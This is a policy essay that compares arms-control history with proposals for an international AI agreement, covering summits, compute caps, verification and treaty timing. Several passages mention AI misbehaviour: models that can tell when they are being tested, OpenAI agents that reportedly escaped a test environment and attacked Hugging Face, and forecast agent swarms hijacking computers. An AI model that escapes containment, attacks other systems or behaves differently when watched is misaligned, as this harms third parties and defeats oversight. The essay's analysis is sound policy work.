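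The most serious objection is that governments delayed because they did not want a limit. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts willingness to negotiate ahead of enforcement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States defends the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it. The ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles are strong evidence against this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims when they signed both.

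The 1987 treaty also shows that a sincere refusal can change, since part of the unwillingness of 1983 came from a problem that better equipment and a new leadership could solve. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections at home either. Negotiators then narrowed the demand, and American engineers designed a sensor for the gate of one Soviet factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide disorganisation than to protect military strength.

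One can distinguish unwillingness from delay by looking at what each government said privately before the weapon was ready, and whether it would accept a halt that required little sacrifice. By these tests, Britain and the United States were unwilling to negotiate on autonomous weapons in 2018, and Nixon was unwilling to discuss MIRVs in 1969. Stalin's order for a crash atomic bomb programme in August 1945 makes it fairly clear that he was unwilling too.

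Johnson's case is different, because he and Rusk had apparently come round to a MIRV ban just as the Soviet government agreed to talks. The invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the talks until after he left office, and the next president wanted the weapon. The delay did damage by changing who made the decision, as well as by letting tests continue. A change of leader during a delay can also help a limit. Britain defended the M85 in 2006 but gave it up in 2008, under a new prime minister who had seen the evidence from Lebanon. The 1968 delay lost a chance to ban MIRVs, though it is unclear from the records how good that chance was.

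## Proposals for an international AI agreement and the pace of AI, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026 governments had issued four summit declarations on AI, set up a UN scientific panel and started a dialogue between the United States and China. None of these limits what a developer may build. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require parties to apply it to national security.

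### Summit declarations and the call for red lines

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the strongest commitments on risk. Sixteen companies promised to set their own limits for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Both countries and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, whose voluntary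 commitments mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits.

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They suggested prohibiting, for example, AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the drafting to governments. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached such an agreement. The British government is aiming for an agreement on safeguards in 2027.

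### Draft treaties that cap training

Private researchers have written the strictest proposals. Most rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft that would ban training above an agreed amount of compute and start negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a more detailed draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. The cap on training runs is about a twentieth of the estimated compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released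 in 2023, so companies would have to return to a scale of training they passed years ago. No government has adopted either draft.

### The UN panel and the US-China dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the risks and opportunities of AI. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026.

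The United States and China have also talked directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit in September 2026 the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely.

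Describing the plan on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week after Bessent spoke, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

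An incident channel is useful even between rivals who refuse any limit, though it leaves each side free to build whatever it likes. The SALT delegations improved the hot line between Washington and Moscow in 1971, eight months before they agreed on missiles.

### The Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement in September 2026. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact.

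*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

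The guardrails on disclosure and outside checks are the easiest to turn into rules, because a government can tell whether a developer filed a report or admitted an evaluator. The guardrail on human control is much harder to turn into a rule. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

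Burnham has not given the Compact a legal form. G20 leaders usually issue political declarations by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken the text or block it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, mentions American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", but one without the two leading AI powers would leave out most of the developers that worry Burnham. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament.

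| Proposal | Legal force | Timetable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summit declarations | Voluntary | No common deadline |
| Call for red lines | A public appeal | Agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Draft treaties capping compute | Binding if states joined | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Advice and discussion | Yearly reports, next meeting in 2027 |
| US-China dialogue | Political understanding | Round due in November 2026 |
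| Manchester Compact | Undecided | During 2027 |

### How fast AI is moving

Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, which could speed up development of the next models. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it gave March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher and said people still decide which ideas to pursue.

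OpenAI reported uneven progress in November, in a report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). In October its agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own work. The company cautioned in September that overall progress would probably be slower than such figures suggest, because research has many bottlenecks.

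The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

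The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters put AI's contribution at 1.7 times, roughly 2 to the power 0.8. Their simpler methods then give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, and their full model gives a median of February 2027.

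This evidence is fairly thin for such a precise date. It rests heavily on one company and on a guess about causes, and several of the other methods use developers' reports of their own productivity. The group has erred in both directions before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they now believe happened by November.

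Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to improve quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society. Faster drug discovery, for example, does not by itself shorten clinical trials. Their argument extends the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

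They also dispute how to measure automated research. Most tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. This weakens extrapolations from OpenAI's task scores, but it affects METR's estimate less because that estimate concerns a company's overall progress. The researchers plan to repeat the trial regularly because the first one tells little about later models.

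If the AI Futures Project is right, a Compact signed in late 2027 would come after most of its estimated dates for the automated researcher. The expert group on autonomous weapons would not report until the following year. On the slower view, companies may still automate much of their research by then, but governments would have longer to deal with the consequences.

### What outsiders could check

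Chips and data centres are the most visible stage of AI development. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres show up in satellite images, planning permits and electricity demand. The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips, but smugglers get around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An international register of chips, with a mandatory check on each chip's location, has been proposed but does not yet exist.

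By a rough calculation, outsiders might notice a training run of 10^26 operations but miss one of 10^25. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, these would draw about 40 megawatts. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period would need only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. Newer chips would need less space.

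A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell which it is doing. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

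Random sampling would make this practical. If 10 per cent of the chips were doing forbidden work, examining 44 chips at random would catch at least one of them 99 times in 100, since 0.9^44 is about 0.01. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, and repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always give the same result. A developer would also not want a rival's inspectors to see its data or methods. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in arms control.

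Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six possible ways to verify compliance with an international AI agreement in a 2025 paper. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through interviews and whistleblower protection, which needs no new hardware. For now, regulators mostly have to rely on what developers report about their training runs.

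**Testing before release.** The British institute and its American counterpart have tested models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with companies. These tests can find dangerous abilities but cannot prove that a model has none, and researchers have found that models can often tell when they are being tested. Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. This is especially serious for automated research, because a company could use a superhuman AI researcher for months without releasing it. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would not cover internal use unless the two governments extended it.

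AI companies can monitor how customers use the models they host, and several laws require them to report serious incidents. An outside inspector would find it much harder to confirm which model a data centre is running, or whether it is the version evaluators tested. Researchers have proposed recording a model's outputs and recomputing a sample of them, but no international agreement uses this method.

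| Stage | Checks in use | Designs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Export licences, satellite images, power data | International chip register, mandatory location checks |
| Training runs | Developers' own reports | Fingerprints and recomputation, sealed monitoring devices |
| Testing before release | Government and independent tests | Agreed international tests covering internal use |
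| Deployment | Company monitoring, incident reports | Proof of which model a data centre runs |

### How compute thresholds age

Governments already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a California law uses the same threshold. Compute is easy to define and developers know it before training, but it is an imperfect measure of capability because developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of compute.

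Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. An ability that first needed C operations will need only c operations after

t = log(C/c) ÷ log(r)

years. If the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations will need 10^25 after log(10) ÷ log(3), or about 2.1 years. A threshold at 10^26 would then miss a model with that ability even if its training used only a tenth of the threshold. The threshold would in fact begin to miss such models almost at once, as soon as the requirement dropped below 10^26.

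The threefold figure is close to the best-known measurement. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. METR's estimate for Anthropic is more recent but covers overall progress. The last two rows below assume that the whole acceleration applies to training efficiency, so they may overstate the efficiency gains.

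| Assumption | Yearly fall | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Worked example | 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Worked example, 1.7 times faster | 6.5-fold | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Worked example, twice as fast | 9-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |

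Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. They can let it reason for longer before answering, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A threshold that counts only the original training misses these gains.

An agreement could lower its threshold on a schedule, but each reduction would bring more ordinary users under the rules and make violations harder to detect. A training run of 10^24 operations would take about 290 chips for 100 days, by the calculation above. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. That would keep the threshold from going out of date as quickly, but inspectors would have to police ideas and small experiments, as a ban on military research would have required. Capability tests measure what a model can do, so they still work when training becomes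 more efficient, but they come after training, when a forbidden model may already exist.

### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies or recall them, and users can remove many safeguards with a little further training. Outsiders can therefore control a model only until its weights are published, much as they could control MIRVs only until the last flight tests.

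Theft could have the same effect as publication. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps its weights. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more effort into making society resilient than into preventing the models' spread.

Inspectors could still look for heavy use of AI. One copy of a large model might run on a few chips, but millions of agents working at once would need a large data centre, which outsiders can find. Inspectors could not easily tell whether the data centre was running a forbidden model, and they would have little chance of finding a small group that used one copy for a cyberattack.

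## When to conclude an AI agreement

Some advocates of an AI agreement want governments to conclude a broad one immediately. Others want commitments that take effect only once a trigger is met, or a narrow or voluntary text that governments tighten later. Sceptics would wait until governments understand the technology better and can check compliance.

### Agreeing early

States usually accept a limit more easily before one of them has an advantage to protect and before the work becomes hard to observe. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) study 128 arms control agreements and apply this argument to autonomous weapons. They want willing states to act before armies depend so heavily on these weapons that none can accept limits. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI laboratories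 can already alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

The best evidence for concluding an AI agreement quickly comes from MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a separate target. A ban on flight tests was the only MIRV ban that outsiders could verify, and each test made it less useful. Limits on AI training may also become harder to verify as developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability.

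The atomic bomb supports the argument less well, since Stalin had ordered a Soviet bomb before talks opened. The United States was about four years ahead on the atomic bomb and five on MIRVs, but its lead in AI is only about eight months, according to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A freeze would therefore lock in a much smaller lead than the MIRV lead Brezhnev refused to accept in 1973. China has nevertheless rejected slowing down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that its foreign ministry dismissed American companies' calls to do so as "fearmongering" in September 2026. Singer thinks China may change its mind if its own companies' models start to behave dangerously.

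An early rule can also be too narrow, as the 1899 declaration on gas shells did not cover gas released from cylinders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), leaves many of its numbers open to later revision. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which each country settled the details of inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A 2026 forum post, *"What exactly would an international AI treaty say?" is a bad objection*, also argues that governments should agree on the goal first.

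But those details took a long time. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) compared five classes of past negotiation. The inspection agreements that richer countries made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 9.4 years on average, while the averages for the other four classes ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 years. Postponing the details would let countries sign sooner, but inspections might not start any sooner.

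Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the right moment has only recently arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic is among the leading AI companies, so it has an interest in the terms of any slowdown. But the history of blinding lasers fits Amodei's view, since governments ignored Sweden's proposals until companies had a weapon nearly ready to sell.

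### Waiting for a trigger

Under a trigger clause, states promise now to act when AI reaches a stated capability or a stated event or measurement occurs. They negotiate and ratify the agreement beforehand, so the commitment could take effect within days of the trigger. According to IFP, a concrete threshold might let people with different forecasts compromise. A government that doubts the danger can sign because it expects never to have to act.

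*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would subject models above a compute threshold to audits and let government safety institutes pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust between the two countries.

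The Baruch Plan was also a conditional promise, and it set no date for the United States to give up its bombs. Such a promise can fail if the parties do not trust whoever decides when the condition has been met. They may also interpret the same evidence differently, as American officials did with the Soviet SS-9 tests.

AI triggers are even less precise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, finds that existing thresholds are mostly qualitative. For instance, companies promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, but the phrase contains no number an outsider could enforce.

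IFP sketches more exact triggers, without endorsing any. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method. Experts could check such a discovery, but by then its developer could already read other people's secrets. Another is an AI system helping to make an effective biological weapon with equipment below a set price, which nobody could fully test for without making the weapon.

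Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could trigger the return of UN sanctions by complaining of a serious violation. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful but could not block it. An AI agreement could similarly start a pause automatically unless the parties voted against it. The drawback would be false alarms, including some that a rival raised on purpose.

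### Starting narrow or voluntary

The Center for a New American Security (2022) argues that small steps on military AI could lay the groundwork for later agreements. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out that states have sometimes restrained themselves successfully under non-binding agreements or with no formal agreement, and that long practice can become customary law. They also call arms control the exception when nations compete.

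A voluntary agreement can come quickly. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six AI companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight by the end of September 2026, less than three weeks after company leaders publicly called for slower development.

The weapons cases give little reason to expect weak early texts to grow stronger on their own. States have never extended the blinding laser protocol to cover production. The guiding principles on autonomous weapons date from 2019, and the 2026 report largely restated them. The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons may also be a poor first step, because neither government seems to have wanted to give up that control.

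The ozone treaties are the best precedent for an agreement that starts weak and is tightened later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research but did not require emissions cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. But a few manufacturers made most of the harmful gases and could develop substitutes, whereas AI has no obvious substitute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI improves exponentially. Finke therefore suggests imposing limits at the start and postponing only the conditions for relaxing them.

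### Waiting and preparing

In early 2025, Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive treaties were nearly impossible, because no great power wanted terms that the others would accept and governments would keep changing their minds about AI during years of talks. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as a technical product law and almost failed once politicians realised how much was at stake. Leicht expects agreements to be narrow reactions to crises, and wants experts to keep short, modular texts "in the drawer" for when those crises come.

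Some delays have helped arms control. Better satellites allowed limits on missile launchers in 1972, and the clearance teams in Lebanon discredited the one per cent dud rate. In both cases people used the time to build something or gather evidence. IFP proposes similar work on AI, including a fully verifiable data centre, research on monitoring equipment, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease. Without such work, waiting would probably leave governments with the same verification problem and more advanced models.

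Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also argues that rapid global progress may need a crisis. A small crisis occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within three months, company leaders had called for slower development, the White House had its accord, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. But neither government limited what companies could build.

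A bigger crisis might produce a stronger agreement, or a bad one. Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because political leaders wrote it under pressure and sidelined their experts. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the crisis that persuades governments to sign an agreement could be the harm they wanted the agreement to prevent.

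Other critics doubt that China would keep an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. In September China rejected a slowdown, which fits poorly with that claim, though it was responding to companies and not to a proposed treaty. Their argument is a good reason to refuse limits that nobody can check, but waiting solves the problem only if verification improves in the meantime.

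### Where arms control is a poor guide

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists several ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is software, it advances faster, private industry leads its development, and it has many civilian uses. Aaron Scher, who advocates a treaty, accepts that the comparison has such limits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he uses the precedents to show that governments have done comparable things, and does not claim that regulating AI would be easy.

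Armies lost very little when they gave up blinding lasers. A limit on general-purpose AI could slow medical research or make software more expensive, and these losses will grow as more businesses depend on AI. This is a reason to conclude an agreement early and to limit only the most dangerous work.

Governments could stop a weapon by cancelling an order, as the Pentagon did in 1995, but AI companies have other customers and can continue without government contracts. American companies may also break antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. However, Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have asked for the tools to pace automated AI development. In the MIRV case, the pressure for restraint came mostly from legislators and officials.

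Engineers knew how many warheads a MIRV would carry before they built it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Outsiders may also have no event like a flight test from which to learn that a new stage has begun. A company could automate its research gradually over many months, and negotiators might not notice when their draft had become obsolete. They would do better to schedule reviews on fixed dates than to wait for a visible warning.

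The ease of copying AI models matters most if an agreement comes late. Governments could still scrap missiles and cluster munitions after fielding them, but negotiators can't count on eliminating an AI model once its weights are public.

### Designs that tolerate delay

Halting AI development during talks would keep the technology from overtaking the draft agreement, but a party could exploit the halt. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations) quotes Anthropic's view that laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

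The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, with more than 50 tests in about two months, and the United States resumed within weeks. The talks still led to a partial ban in 1963. Unlike those explosions, a secret AI training run might not be easy to detect. If Chinese companies kept working while American ones stopped, the American companies could lose an eight-month lead in about eight months.

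A halt would therefore be safer if it lasted a few months at a time and the parties agreed in advance how to respond to a violation. The 1936 London naval treaty had a similar rule for states that did not join. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States fitted larger guns. But such a clause lets one holdout loosen the limit for everybody.

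Governments can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as Syria did with the chemical weapons ban in 2013. This avoids the delay of ratification, but inspectors may not be ready and legislatures may not have approved the terms. A new president could also stop applying the treaty, much as Nixon declined to be bound by any agreement that Johnson made.

The chemical weapons ban covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. An AI agreement could similarly restrict any system that can copy itself or carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Such a rule would last longer than one naming a model type or an amount of compute, but Finke notes that nobody has defined these abilities in a way that withstands deliberate evasion.

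**Scheduled revision.** Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have governments meet at least once a year to review its compute threshold. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting a two-thirds majority tighten existing cuts for all parties without new ratification. With scheduled revision, legislatures must approve a treaty whose demands will change, and companies can lobby at every review.

**Expiry dates.** The 1899 ban on air bombing lapsed two years before governments met to renew it, so a renewal conference should come well before an agreement expires. Finke recommends a five-year limit on AI training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest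 construction of a very large data centre took about four months. An expiry date makes joining less risky, but companies that expect the limit to end can stockpile chips and start large training runs the day after it does. A limit that continued unless governments voted to end it would not lapse by accident, but fewer governments would sign it.

Majority voting removes each state's veto, but an outvoted state can leave. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits ended for everyone two years later. Voting would not help in a treaty between only the United States and China, where neither could outvote the other. In a larger treaty it would work best for technical updates, while new duties would still need each government's consent.

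### A two-year mandate against three forecasts

Suppose governments start a two-year drafting mandate, like the one for autonomous weapons, in January 2027. Ratification would then add time. A treaty between two countries might need about six months, as the 1987 missile treaty did, but the blinding laser protocol needed 2.8 years and the chemical weapons ban needed 4.3, from January 1993 to April 1997. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS agreement take?* (2023), a Bristol AI Safety Centre report, estimates that a new inspection body would need about six more months before its first audits.

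If the trigger has the same chance of arriving in any month, the chance that an instrument is in effect first is

P = e^(−L/T)

where L is the years until the instrument takes effect and T is the average wait for the trigger.

| Instrument | Years until effect | Trigger in 1 year on average | In 3 years | In 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary text agreed in three months | 0.25 | 78% | 92% | 98% |
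| Treaty applied from signature | 2.0 | 14% | 51% | 82% |
| Two-country treaty, ratified | 2.5 | 8% | 43% | 78% |
| The same, with inspectors working | 3.0 | 5% | 37% | 74% |
| Many countries, ratified like the laser protocol | 4.8 | 1% | 20% | 62% |
| Many countries, ratified like the chemical weapons ban | 6.3 | Under 1% | 12% | 53% |

If AI instead follows a steady trend and the trigger is almost certainly three years away, a treaty that takes 2.5 years would be ready and one that takes 4.8 years would not. The table's figures also depend on the drafters finishing on time. Guest expected a US-China agreement to take about four years, with a range of two to eight, even after leaders and the public were seriously alarmed. Four years of talks plus six months of ratification would cut the two-country treaty's chance of being ready in time from 43 to 22 per cent in the three-year case. Renewing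 the two-year mandate once would have the same effect.

With a one-year trigger, governments would have to rely on measures they can put in place within months, such as the US-China incident channel, shared testing methods, company commitments backed by national law, or a short halt. Most of these would not limit capabilities. A treaty begun now would mainly govern what happened after the trigger.

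If the trigger is three years away, the best fit is a treaty between the United States and China that both countries apply from signature. It could contain stricter duties that start at the trigger, and engineers could develop the monitoring equipment while diplomats drafted the treaty. Voluntary measures would have to cover the first two years.

A ten-year trigger would give governments time for a broad treaty with inspectors, but a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would drop about 22-fold during a ratification as long as the laser protocol's. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, in which case the drop would exceed 600-fold. The treaty would therefore need to let its parties lower the threshold before it entered into force.
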